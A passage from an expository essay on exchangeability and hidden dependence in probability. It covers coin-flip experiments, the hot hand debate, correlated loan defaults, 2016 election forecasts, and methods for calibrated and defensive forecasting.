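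Suppose the bettor has learned from earlier tosses that results repeat with probability 0.6. If the last toss before the pair landed heads, a pair with one head and one tail is HT with probability 0.6 and TH with probability 0.4. The best bet multiplies the capital by 1.2 if the order is HT and by 0.8 if it is TH. Since 60% of the pairs in this chain match and allow no bet, the capital grows at a rate of only 0.004 per toss, a fifth of the rate for the e-process. This test also can't detect the HHTT pattern, because the two results in each pair always match and the bettor never gets to bet.

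Saha and Ramdas compare the three methods:

| | E-process | Conformal test | Pairwise betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it suit? | Results of a few kinds | Any | Any |
| When may the tester stop? | At any time, using all the data | At any time, using only the p-values | After any complete pair |
| Had anyone proved by 2023 that the capital grows against Markov chains? | Yes | No | Yes |

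### The same-side bias in 350,757 flips

In the experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, each flip after the first in a run started from the side that had just landed up, so the same-side bias showed up in the order of heads and tails. If the flippers had chosen the starting side at random for every flip, the same wobble would have produced results exactly like those of a fair coin, and no test on the heads and tails alone could have found the bias.

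Five students made about 15,000 flips each, 35 people took part in coin-flipping marathons of up to 12 hours, and others joined after an appeal on Twitter. They used 44 kinds of coin and filmed themselves. The coins landed on their starting side in 178,079 flips, or 50.8%.

The experimenters knew from the physical model what to look for. A test that simply counts repeats, with a 5% false-alarm rate, needs about 31,000 flips to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 0.508. The e-process needs about 110,000 because it limits false alarms at every possible stopping time and spreads its bets over all chains. Kerrich's 10,000 tosses would probably have been too few even if he had recorded the starting sides.

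If every flip has the same probability of landing on its starting side, the model's prediction of about 51% fits the data 1.76 × 10¹⁷ times better than no bias does. But the flippers' individual rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, so Bartoš and colleagues repeated the analysis, allowing the probability to differ between people. The ratio fell to 2,359, because extra flips by the same person then add less information about people in general, and only 48 people took part. This is still very strong evidence for an average bias. Without the four flippers whose rates exceeded 53%, the average falls to 50.6% and the ratio to 787.

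The bias also seems to fade with practice. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it starts at about 51.5% and that around 10,000 flips may practically remove it, although they can't rule out tiredness or loss of attention as the cause. So even one person's flips are not exactly a Markov chain with constant probabilities.

The flippers knew what the experiment was testing, and some could conceivably have influenced their results. Bartoš and colleagues think this is unlikely, and an audit of the videos found nothing suspicious. In an informal replication by McGaw, 820 people flipped a coin ten times each, and it landed on the side it started on 50.9% of the time. This agrees with the main result, but 8,200 flips are too few to establish such a small bias on their own.

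### The hot hand in basketball

Basketball fans and players widely believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985 the psychologists Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this in a shooting experiment with 26 players. They compared how often each player scored after streaks of hits and after streaks of misses, and found no convincing sign that the outcome of a shot depended on the shots before it. They described shooting as "analogous to coin tossing" and the belief in the hot hand as a "cognitive illusion", and most researchers agreed for the next three decades.

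Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, discovered that this comparison is biased against finding a hot hand. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times and writes down the result of every toss that follows a head. Two of the eight possible sequences, TTT and TTH, give them nothing to write down. The other six are equally probable:

| Sequence | Results written down | Proportion of heads |
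|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the six proportions is 5/12. Pooling the eight recorded results would give 1/2, since four of them are heads. The average is lower because HHH counts as one sequence although it supplies two of the four heads.

The bias comes from the same effect as drawing from an urn without replacement. If we know that a record of n tosses contains h heads, every arrangement of them is equally probable. Once we set aside one head to look at the toss after it, h−1 heads remain among the other n−1 tosses, so the expected proportion of heads after a head is (h−1)/(n−1). For 50 heads in 100 tosses, this is 49/99, or about 0.495.

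Longer streaks make the bias much larger. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is only about 0.35. So if a player makes half of 100 shots and also half of the shots that follow five hits in a row, these equal rates suggest a hot hand.

After correcting for the bias, Miller and Sanjurjo found significant evidence of streaks in the 1985 data, with large effects. The correction also reversed the results of two later studies that had seemed to confirm the original finding. Miller and Sanjurjo concluded that the hot hand is real and that the supposed fallacy itself "can be viewed as a fallacy."

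Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) are more cautious in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*. They use permutation tests, which shuffle a player's results many times and check how often the shuffled records are as streaky as the real one. Shuffled records have the same selection bias as the original, so the bias can't distort the comparison. Shuffling also makes this a direct test of exchangeability.

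After allowing for the number of players tested, Ritzwoller and Romano could consistently reject randomness for only one of the 26, known as Shooter 109. He made 16 shots in a row immediately after missing 15 out of 18. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had noticed him, but said that one significant result in 26 might be expected by chance. Ritzwoller and Romano show that his record is too extreme for that explanation, but also that the evidence against randomness in this experiment is limited to him.

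This doesn't show that the other 25 players' shots behave like coin flips. Ritzwoller and Romano calculate that none of the four controlled experiments they examined had enough power to detect plausible amounts of streakiness. They judged what was plausible from how much shooting percentages vary among professional players. Suppose a player hits 55% of shots after a hit and 45% after a miss. In 100 shots, a test at the 5% level that counts how often a shot has the same result as the previous one would detect this only about a quarter of the time.

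Even a clear rejection would not show that making one shot helps a player make the next. Ritzwoller and Romano note that researchers often leave it unclear whether "hot hand" means a causal effect or only a correlation between shots. A player who shoots better in the second half of a session would produce clusters of hits even if no shot affected any other, as the simulated coin produced clusters of outcomes when its bias changed.

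The experiments also do not show whether fans exaggerate the hot hand, which was the original question. That depends on how large the effect is and how large people believe it to be, but Ritzwoller and Romano find that existing estimates of the two are not directly comparable. They call for much larger data sets and more careful measurement of people's beliefs.

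## What it costs to ignore undetected dependence

If a basketball player's shots repeat the previous result 55% of the time, a test on 100 shots would usually miss the dependence. A forecaster who treats the shots as independent would be wrong but unlikely to find out. How much this error affects the forecast depends mainly on what the forecaster is predicting.

### Weak evidence and small losses

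The log score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 and one of 0.5 scores −0.69, so higher scores are better. The score for a series of forecasts is the sum of the individual scores.

Suppose one forecaster assumes that trials are independent and another allows for some kind of dependence. The second forecaster's lead in total log score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of dependence. This ratio also equals the capital of a bettor who starts with 1, trusts the second forecaster, and bets at odds that the first considers fair. So the first forecaster can't fall far behind without strong evidence for dependence appearing. If the ratio has never passed 20, ignoring the dependence has lowered the total log score by at most ln 20, or 3.0. Over 1,000 forecasts, this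 is equivalent to giving each actual result a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.5015.

The e-process of Ramdas and colleagues uses a slightly different benchmark, the coin that best fits the finished record, which nobody could have chosen in advance. The total log loss of a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule exceeds that coin's by at most ln(n+1), or 6.9 after 1,000 tosses. If the e-process is then below 20, this forecaster's loss exceeds that of someone who averages over all Markov chains by at most 6.9 + ln 20, or about 10.

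For a chain that starts with a fair toss and then repeats the last result with probability 0.5 + ε, the loss is easy to calculate. Someone who knows the chain gives a repeat the probability 0.5 + ε. Compared with a forecaster who always gives 0.5, this person gains ln(1+2ε) after a repeat and ln(1−2ε), a negative amount, after a switch. The average gain per forecast is

(0.5+ε) ln(1+2ε) + (0.5−ε) ln(1−2ε) ≈ 2ε²

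With ε = 0.01, this is 0.0002. At that rate the likelihood ratio takes about 15,000 trials to reach 20, and a bettor who knew the chain would typically turn 1 into only 1.22 over a thousand bets. After 15,000 trials the logarithm of the ratio averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so about one time in nine the record still favours independence by chance.

A longer record lets a test detect weaker dependence, but ignoring weaker dependence also adds less loss per forecast, and the two effects cancel. A 5% test that counts repeats over n trials has an 80% chance of detecting the dependence if ε is about 1.4/√n. Ignoring dependence of that strength adds a total loss of 2ε²n, or about 3.9, over those n trials, whether n is a thousand or a million.

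This is a good argument for not worrying about a dependence that someone has looked for and not found, but it doesn't cover patterns that nobody has bet on. The test for Markov chains found no evidence of dependence in HHTTHHTT…, yet a forecaster who knew that pattern would have gained ln 2, or 0.69, on almost every toss. The argument also assumes that the forecaster predicts one result at a time, after seeing all the earlier ones.

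### Totals and runs

Suppose that the forecaster instead has to predict the number of heads in 10,000 tosses. In the chain with ε = 0.01, neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.02, results two places apart have a correlation of 0.0004, and the rest hardly matter. The variance of the total rises by a factor of

(1+2ε) / (1−2ε) = 1.04

The standard deviation is therefore 51 heads instead of 50. A surplus of at least 150 heads, three standard deviations under independence, becomes about 1.2 times as probable, an error most people would find acceptable.

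For long runs, however, the error is large. A run of 100 equal results contains 99 repeats, each 1.02 times as probable as under independence, so the whole run is 1.02⁹⁹, or about seven times, as probable. A strictly alternating sequence of 100 results is about a seventh as probable as under independence.

Jaynes derives a rule of thumb from such sequences. For an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls, the probability of a particular record, divided by its probability under independence, is roughly

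exp[2ε × (repeats − switches)]

This is why he trusts independence for fewer than 100 draws when ε = 0.01, and warns that beyond this "we might delude ourselves by using it". A real urn could have an ε of this size. His rough argument about layers implies such a value if the next draw comes from a group of fifty balls that includes the returned one.

This is compatible with the 15,000 trials needed to gather evidence, because Jaynes's rule concerns the sequences that dependence affects most. In a typical record of n draws, the numbers of repeats and switches differ by only about √n. For 100 draws, the exponent is therefore about 0.2 in size, and the probability of the record is wrong by about 20%. The error in the probability of a run grows in proportion to ε, but the average gain in log score grows in proportion to ε², which is much smaller.

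| With ε = 0.01 | Number of trials | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of an unbroken run is wrong by a factor of 2.7 | 50 | 1/(2ε) |
| The probability of a typical record is wrong by a factor of 2.7 | 2,500 | 1/(4ε²) |
| The average evidence reaches a likelihood ratio of 20 | 15,000 | ln 20/(2ε²) |
| The standard deviation of the total is wrong by more than about 2% | Never | |

So Jaynes's limit is too strict for someone who only wants to predict totals. It suits someone who cares about runs, although a run of 100 in this chain is still too improbable (about 1 in 10²⁹) for anyone ever to see. Stronger dependence affects runs that people do see. If each result repeats with probability 0.6, the probability of twenty equal results in a row is 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 524,000 if each repeats with probability 0.5, as under independence. Jaynes calls long runs "notorious" in real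 repeated experiments whose conditions seem constant, but he gives no examples.

### What shaking the urn achieves

These errors are behind Jaynes's complaint that "randomization" means discarding relevant information. In his sarcastic account, people can't calculate where a ball returned to the urn will lie, so they shake the urn, which makes the calculation even harder. They then assert that shaking has made all the details irrelevant, and dignify this step by calling it "randomization".

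Jaynes uses the approximation too, but he objects to treating the resulting equations as exact and drawing conclusions about endless series from them. In the earlier example of his model, with 60% red balls and ε = δ = 0.1, red comes up on 62.5% of draws in the long run. Someone who assumed independence would expect 6,000 reds in 10,000 draws, give or take about 100, but would get about 6,250.

He also mentions a televised lottery that set the order in which young American men had to report for military service. Officials drew the numbers from a fish bowl, and someone complained that they hadn't shaken it enough. Jaynes asks who this was unfair to. He thinks it could only have been unfair to the men whose numbers were on top, whoever they were, and that more shaking wouldn't have changed this. In his view, shaking only prevents anyone from deliberately influencing the result.

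That seems to understate what shaking does. Someone who watched the numbers go in might have known roughly whose numbers were on top, and more shaking would have made that knowledge useless. A forecaster who offers bets on an urn has the same reason to shake it well, because the main danger is a customer who knows more than the forecaster does.

Jaynes is more persuasive about cases that involve no urn. He calls the comparison with an urn "dangerously misleading" for wind speeds, the weight of a baby or the price of a commodity. He says people who make the comparison anyway end up assuming strict independence whatever the circumstances.

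### A cause that every trial shares

In a chain, dependence fades with distance. A cause that affects all the trials alike is far more damaging, because the correlation between two results is then the same however far apart they are. If n results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of the total = nσ² × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

For 10,000 results with a correlation of 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 101, so the standard deviation is about ten times its value under independence.

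By O'Neill's formula, the correlation between two tosses of a coin of unknown bias is the variance of the bias divided by the variance of a single toss. A correlation of 0.01 therefore describes a coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55. The chain with ε = 0.01 has twice this correlation between neighbours, but does much less harm:

| Forecast | Chain that repeats with probability 0.51 | Coin with a bias of 0.45 or 0.55 |
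|---|---|---|
| A single toss far ahead | Independence gives the right probability | Independence gives the right probability |
| Standard deviation of heads in 10,000 tosses | 51 instead of 50 | 502 instead of 50 |
| 100 equal results in a row | 7 times as probable | 6,900 times as probable |

The number of heads will almost certainly be near 4,500 or near 5,500, but someone who assumes independent fair tosses will be 95% sure that it lies between about 4,900 and 5,100.

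As with the coin from the bag, no test on a single series can reveal this dependence. Several hundred tosses will probably show that the coin isn't fair, but not that the next coin might be biased the other way.

A forecaster with exchangeable beliefs who is properly unsure of θ avoids the error from the start. But a forecaster who knows the average of θ over many series may mistakenly treat θ itself as known. This mistake is fairly easy to correct if the results arrive one by one, but if they all arrive together, the forecast for the total depends entirely on how widely the forecaster spread μ beforehand.

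### Loans that default together

Suppose a bank has 1,000 similar loans, each with a 5% probability of default in a given year. The bank expects 50 defaults, and wants to know how many it must be able to survive in a very bad year.

Standard models of such a portfolio assume a default rate Q that changes with the economy. Given Q, borrowers default independently. This is de Finetti's mixture, with Q as θ and the distribution of Q across states of the economy as μ. Frey and McNeil (2002), in *VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks*, consider exchangeability the correct way to express that a group of borrowers is homogeneous. *Comparison Results for Exchangeable Credit Risk Portfolios* derives the mixture from de Finetti's theorem and ranks the risk of portfolios by how spread out their mixing distributions are.

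Frey and McNeil calculated the losses for two small correlations between defaults. The table uses the model in which borrowers' asset values follow a normal distribution, and adds a row for independence.

| Correlation between two defaults | Probability that two given loans both default | Defaults exceeded in 1 year in 100 | Defaults exceeded in 1 year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 67 | 73 |
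| 0.0255 | 0.0037 | 169 | 241 |
| 0.0578 | 0.0052 | 250 | 384 |

A bank that assumed independence and kept enough capital for 67 defaults would expect to run short once a century. With a correlation of 0.0255, it would run short about one year in four.

Making more loans doesn't solve the problem. If defaults were independent, the 1-in-100 level would fall from 6.7% of loans in a portfolio of 1,000 to 5.5% in one of 10,000. In the mixture model it stays at about 17%, because a bigger portfolio averages out the luck of individual borrowers but not the state of the economy. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, prove that the loss at any such level eventually grows in proportion to the size of the portfolio.

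They also estimated correlations from Standard & Poor's records of company defaults between 1981 and 2000. For companies rated B, about 5% of which default in a year, the correlation was 0.013. Among 1,000 such companies, even this small correlation makes the standard deviation of the number of defaults almost four times as large as it would be if defaults were independent. Their main example is a portfolio of 10,000 companies, most of them with poor ratings, of which about 780 are expected to default in a year. If defaults were independent, the number would exceed about 840 in only 1 year in 100. Under their model, that 1-in-100 level is 1,652, and the 1-in-1,000 level is 2,039.

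The correlation is hard to estimate even from such a long record, because twenty years provide only twenty values of Q, however many companies default. Frey and McNeil simulated 5,000 records of twenty years each. For companies similar to those rated B, the best method had a typical error of 13% for the default probability but 37% for the correlation. For safer companies, the error in the correlation was almost 50%.

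The shape of the mixing distribution also matters, at least for the worst years. In every comparison here, the expected number of defaults in the portfolio of 1,000 is 50. Across three standard models with the same default probability and the same correlation between defaults, the 1-in-100 level ranges from 162 to 175 defaults and the 1-in-1,000 level from 218 to 265. Fixing the correlation between asset values instead allows much larger errors. When Frey and McNeil kept that correlation at 0.1 but made extreme changes in value more likely to hit many companies together, the 1-in-100 level rose from 170 to 255 in one version and 320 in another.

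A bank can't discover the right shape by studying the order in which its borrowers default, but it can check how much its conclusions depend on the shape it chooses. In *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk*, Ansari and Lütkebohmert (2024) derive risk bounds that hold for whole classes of mixture models in which defaults depend on a common factor.

### The 2016 election

American presidential elections pose a similar problem with fewer trials. Candidates win electoral votes state by state, and pollsters survey each state separately. But pollsters use similar methods and can miss the same kinds of voter everywhere, so their errors may favour the same candidate in many states. If the errors were independent, those favouring one candidate would tend to cancel those favouring the other.

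In 2016, election forecasters had nearly the same data but gave Donald Trump very different chances of beating Hillary Clinton. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him 29%, while other models that The New York Times tracked gave him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%. According to Votamatic (2016), another forecasting site, every poll-based model had the same most likely result, in which Clinton won the same states and 323 electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight had less confidence in the polls, which made both a Trump victory and a Clinton landslide more probable in its forecast.

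In its final forecast, Daily Kos (2016), a left-leaning site, gave Clinton an 88% chance of winning Florida and a 75% chance of winning North Carolina. It explained that Trump needed both, plus one of the states where her chance was 99%, and that only an industry-wide polling error on the scale of 1948, when Truman unexpectedly beat Dewey, could stop her. Daily Kos identified the right danger but mistakenly treated it as almost impossible.

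Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, had given Clinton about a 99% chance of winning. *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016), published on election day, put it at 93%, after he revised the assumed polling error to 1.1 percentage points. The next day, in *Looking ahead* (Wang, 2016), he wrote that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five, which explained why his 99% was higher than other sites' figures. He later explained in *The New Gilded Age, By The Numbers* that a single line in his program set this error. He had put it at less than one percentage point, but it turned out to be about two. Setting it to two would have given Clinton a 68% chance.

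Quanta Magazine (2016) made a similar point about Michigan, where the polls were off by four points. It compares two hypothetical models that gave Clinton a 70% and a 99% chance of winning. Allowing for the four-point error would have reduced these to 47% and 37%. All four figures are consistent with a predicted lead of 3.5 points and a typical error of about 6.7 points in the 70% model and 1.5 in the 99% model. So two models could predict the same lead and still differ by 29 percentage points on Clinton's chance of winning.

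Getting individual states right did not keep a forecaster from being far too confident about the overall winner. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* credits Wang with more correct states than anyone else, saying he had Trump winning North Carolina, although the map in his final projections gave that state to Clinton. The forecasts for separate states can all be reasonable even when the overall forecast is not, just as a bank can know each borrower's default probability and still fail.

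Chance's *Epic Fail?* illustrates this with Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, three similar states that Trump won against expectations. FiveThirtyEight had given him chances of 21.1%, 23% and 16.5%. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 125 chance of winning all three, but that would be right only if the states were independent, and FiveThirtyEight had explicitly assumed that they were not. Given only the three separate figures, his chance of winning all three could be anything up to 16.5%, about twenty times the result of multiplying. On election night, television commentators understood that Trump's strong showing in Pennsylvania improved his chances in the other two.

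The election shows how uneven the penalty for ignoring a shared error is, though one result can't prove that 29% was right. A forecaster who had given Trump 1% scored 3.4 below FiveThirtyEight in log score when he won, but would have scored only 0.33 above it if Clinton had won. Even if 71% were the right probability for the favourite every time, a forecaster who always said 99% would be ahead of one who always said 71% after three elections more than a third of the time. For both election forecasters and banks, a few good years are therefore poor evidence that a shared cause is unimportant.

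By 2024 some forecasters were openly describing how polling errors could be shared across states. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) quotes a forecast from the week before that election, in which Trump would win all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes if the polling error of 2020 recurred, and Kamala Harris would win all seven and 319 electoral votes if the polls overestimated him by four points everywhere. Trump won all seven, with 312 electoral votes. If the seven states had been independent and evenly balanced, the probability of either candidate winning them all would have been only 1 in 64.

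### When it is safe to ignore dependence

Ignoring dependence is safest for someone who sees each result before predicting the next and loses about the same small amount on every mistake. Suppose 1,000 tosses have passed a test that counts repeats. The test could easily have missed a tendency to repeat with ε up to about 0.044. Ignoring one that large would worsen the forecaster's log score by about 4 over the next 1,000 tosses. Over the next 100,000 it would worsen the score by about 390, but only if the forecaster stopped testing, because the longer record would almost certainly reveal the tendency. A test for one pattern may not reveal others, even in a long record, so the tester should choose which patterns to test for by thinking about how the results come about.

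To forecast a total, the forecaster needs to know about shared causes, and much smaller correlations matter. The variance formula shows that a correlation is harmless only if it is much smaller than 1/n. Among 10,000 results, a correlation of 0.0001 roughly doubles the variance. Detecting one this small requires comparing how much totals vary across many separate series, such as different years or elections. With only a few series, it is safer to assume some shared variation than to assume none because no test has found it.

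Undetected dependence is most costly when a payout depends on a rare event. Suppose someone sells bets on twenty equal results in a row, at twice the price that independence makes fair. If ε is 0.044, such a run is about five times as probable as the seller thinks, so the seller will on average pay out about two and a half times as much as the bets bring in. The seller would have had no warning from the thousand tosses that passed the test, and would probably profit on every bet for years before the first loss.

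## Forecasting without assuming exchangeability

Every forecaster so far assumed something about how trials are related, and did badly when that assumption was wrong. Another approach is to assume nothing about the trials and judge forecasts only by how well they match the results. The usual standard is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance, and so on.

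### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. This forecaster starts with a probability distribution over all future weather and conditions on each day's weather before forecasting the next day's. The result holds for any such distribution, whether or not it is exchangeable.

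A tester selects days to check. In deciding whether to include a day, the tester may use anything the forecaster knew the day before, including the forecast itself, and so could pick all the days with forecasts near 30%. If the tester never stops selecting days, the forecaster is certain that the gap between the proportion of those days that are rainy and their average forecast will shrink to zero.

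For the proof, let e_i be the error on the i-th selected day: 1 minus the forecast if it rained, and 0 minus the forecast if it didn't. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, and a variance of at most 1/4. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of the sum e_1 + e_2/2 + e_3/3 + … is at most

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24

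By the martingale convergence theorem, a sum of such errors converges with probability one if its variance stays bounded. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average (e_1 + … + e_n)/n goes to zero.

This condition is strong because the tester can choose which days to check. Suppose someone applies Laplace's rule to the chain that repeats its last result with probability 0.6. The forecasts settle near 0.5 and half the tosses land heads, so the forecaster looks calibrated. But if the tester selects only tosses that follow a head, 60% of them land heads.

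Dawid found his theorem troubling. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the probability that the maximum exceeds the named temperature on at least 80 of the first 100 days is about one in 1.8 billion. Even if this happens, the forecaster can't coherently conclude that the forecasts run too low, because each new forecast already takes the earlier results into account.

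Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated, and sensible ones know that they might be. Yet to be coherent, they must assign probability zero to being poorly calibrated in the long run. This conflicts with the principle that only impossible events should have probability zero, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. Dawid wrote that "my confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken". He suggested people treat their own probabilities like the output of a computer system, and change them when they clearly fail. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not lead to better forecasts.

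In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem describes someone who has listed every event that could affect a forecast, including future discoveries in meteorology, and has decided how to respond to each. Such a person has no reason to change anything after a run of poor forecasts, and no finite record can contradict a belief about a limit. This is a fair defence of the ideal forecaster, but actual forecasters have only a rough version of such a complete probability distribution, which seems a good reason to let them revise it.

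Dawid wondered whether some coherent distribution could be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can be. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance. If the forecast is x, the opponent makes it rain with probability x + ½ when x is at most ½, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. The opponent can use this method against any fixed forecasting rule, Bayesian or not.

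### Randomized forecasts

The opponent's trick depends on knowing the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence. In the usual setting, described by Gupta and Ramdas (2022) in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the random choices.

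Foster and Vohra give a short proof in *Calibration* (2011). The number of days is fixed, and the forecaster can use only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The forecaster's calibration score is the squared difference between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain on all days with that forecast, averaged over the days. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero.

Suppose the opponent had to reveal a strategy first, though not the results of any random choices in it. The forecaster could calculate the probability of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. With enough days, the expected calibration score would be at most 1/k. The game is finite and one player's loss is the other's gain, so the minimax theorem applies. It implies that the forecaster can guarantee the same bound without knowing the opponent's strategy, by choosing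 among forecasting methods at random with suitable probabilities.

The proof shows that a suitable random strategy exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. A later method calculates each forecast directly.

### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) turns a test of forecasts into a method for making them. As in the tests of exchangeability, a bettor, called Skeptic, tries to make money from bad probabilities, but now the forecaster sees Skeptic's plan before making each forecast.

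The plan is a function S(p), the amount Skeptic will stake on rain if the forecast is p. A negative amount is a bet against rain. The function must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast changes the stake only slightly. The forecaster chooses p, and then y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Skeptic's capital changes by

S(p) × (y − p)

The forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster chooses that p, and Skeptic's capital stays the same.
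- If S(p) is positive for every p, the forecaster chooses 1. Then y − p is either 0 or −1, so Skeptic breaks even or loses.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, the forecaster chooses 0. Then y − p is either 0 or 1, and with a negative stake Skeptic again breaks even or loses.

There are no other cases, because a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. Skeptic's capital therefore never grows. The argument holds however the weather is determined, even if an opponent chooses it after seeing the forecast.

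To produce calibrated forecasts, the forecaster plays against a Skeptic who would get rich if the forecasts were badly calibrated. In a simplified version,

S(p) = sum over past days of K(p, p_i) × (y_i − p_i)

where p_i and y_i are the forecast and the result on day i, and K(p, p_i) is close to 1 when the two forecasts are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. S(p) is positive if it has rained more often than expected on days with forecasts near p. The forecaster looks for a probability at which the past errors cancel out.

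Vovk and colleagues compared this method with Laplace's rule on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, the two methods gave almost the same probabilities. When the zeros began, the defensive forecasts for a 1 fell fairly quickly. Under Laplace's rule, which ignores order, the probability of a 1 would still be about 0.25 after the thousand zeros, and only about 0.5 after the thousand ones that followed.

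Defensive forecasts are not random, so an opponent can still make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Against this opponent, the forecasts approach 50%, and those on rainy days soon differ from those on dry days by too little to measure. Rounded to the nearest percent, nearly all the forecasts are 50%, and it rains on about half the days.

A little randomness also removes this flaw. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, round each defensive forecast at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid. With steps of 0.05, for example, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. If the grid gets finer as the number of days T grows, the total error for any stated probability grows roughly as T^(2/3), so it becomes a negligible fraction of T. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, had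 already derived the randomized method from the continuous one by smoothing the tests.

### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

Forecasts can meet such guarantees and still be poor. Suppose the only requirement is that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. The method of Perdomo and Recht then forecasts a probability of 0 on the first day, and afterwards 1 if it rained the day before and 0 if it didn't. After T days, the forecasts add up to the number of rainy days in the first T − 1 days, so the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at most 1/T. Yet if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, every forecast is wrong.

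This forecaster would fail a calibration test, but calibration doesn't measure knowledge either. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) gives an example in which rainy and dry days alternate. Someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who forecasts 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, does distinguish them. It is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score is what the Brier score would be if each forecast were replaced by the frequency of rain on all the days with that forecast. It is low if grouping the days by forecast separates rainy days from dry ones.

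| Forecasts when rainy and dry days alternate | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% before rain, 0% before a dry day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% before rain, 10% before a dry day | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The previous day's weather, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful than the one who always says 50%. The last one separates the days perfectly but has the labels reversed. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" method corrects such errors. When the other forecaster says 70%, the method forecasts the frequency of rain on past days when they said 70%. In the long run, the resulting Brier score is no worse than the other forecaster's refinement score. Dawid had called this kind of recalibration incoherent for a Bayesian who adjusts their own forecasts day by day.

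Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, ask whether these results depend on squaring the errors. They consider every bounded scoring rule under which forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe. This excludes the log score, which is unbounded. Calibration carries over to all these rules, so people who act on calibrated forecasts as if they were true probabilities could not do better in the long run by treating every "30%" as some other number, whatever they are deciding. Calibeating under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating under the other rules, but the simple procedure above works for all the rules that are smooth enough.

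A tester can also demand calibration on selected days, as Dawid did. On the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated on the odd-numbered days and on the even-numbered days, but not on the days that follow two zeros, when the outcome is always 1. Foster and Vohra report a theorem of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that for any list of selection rules, some randomized method is eventually calibrated under every rule on the list, whatever the sequence. The list can even be infinite and contain every rule a computer can follow. Such a method would eventually learn the pattern above, but the theorem doesn't bound how long that takes.

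### Combining forecasters

A guarantee that forecasts will be nearly as good as the best of several named methods is often more useful. Suppose N forecasters each state a probability before every trial. For the log score, the method of Perdomo and Recht reduces to averaging these probabilities, weighting each forecaster by the product of the probabilities they gave to the results so far. The total log loss then exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most ln N.

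This is Bayes' rule with equal starting weights, but the guarantee doesn't require anyone to believe that one of the forecasters is right. The probability that the combined forecasts give the whole record is the average of the N forecasters' probabilities for it. An average of N positive numbers is at least 1/N of the largest, and taking logarithms gives the limit.

Someone who can't decide whether order matters can therefore combine Laplace's rule with the average over all Markov chains, giving each equal weight. The combination's total log loss exceeds that of the better of the two by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For the twenty alternating tosses, the combination assigns a probability of about 1/440, which is about half the probability under the Markov average and 8,800 times the probability under Laplace's rule.

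However, the combination is only as good as the best method on the list, so it will do badly if every method does. Perdomo and Recht stress that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

### Testing whether an expert knows anything

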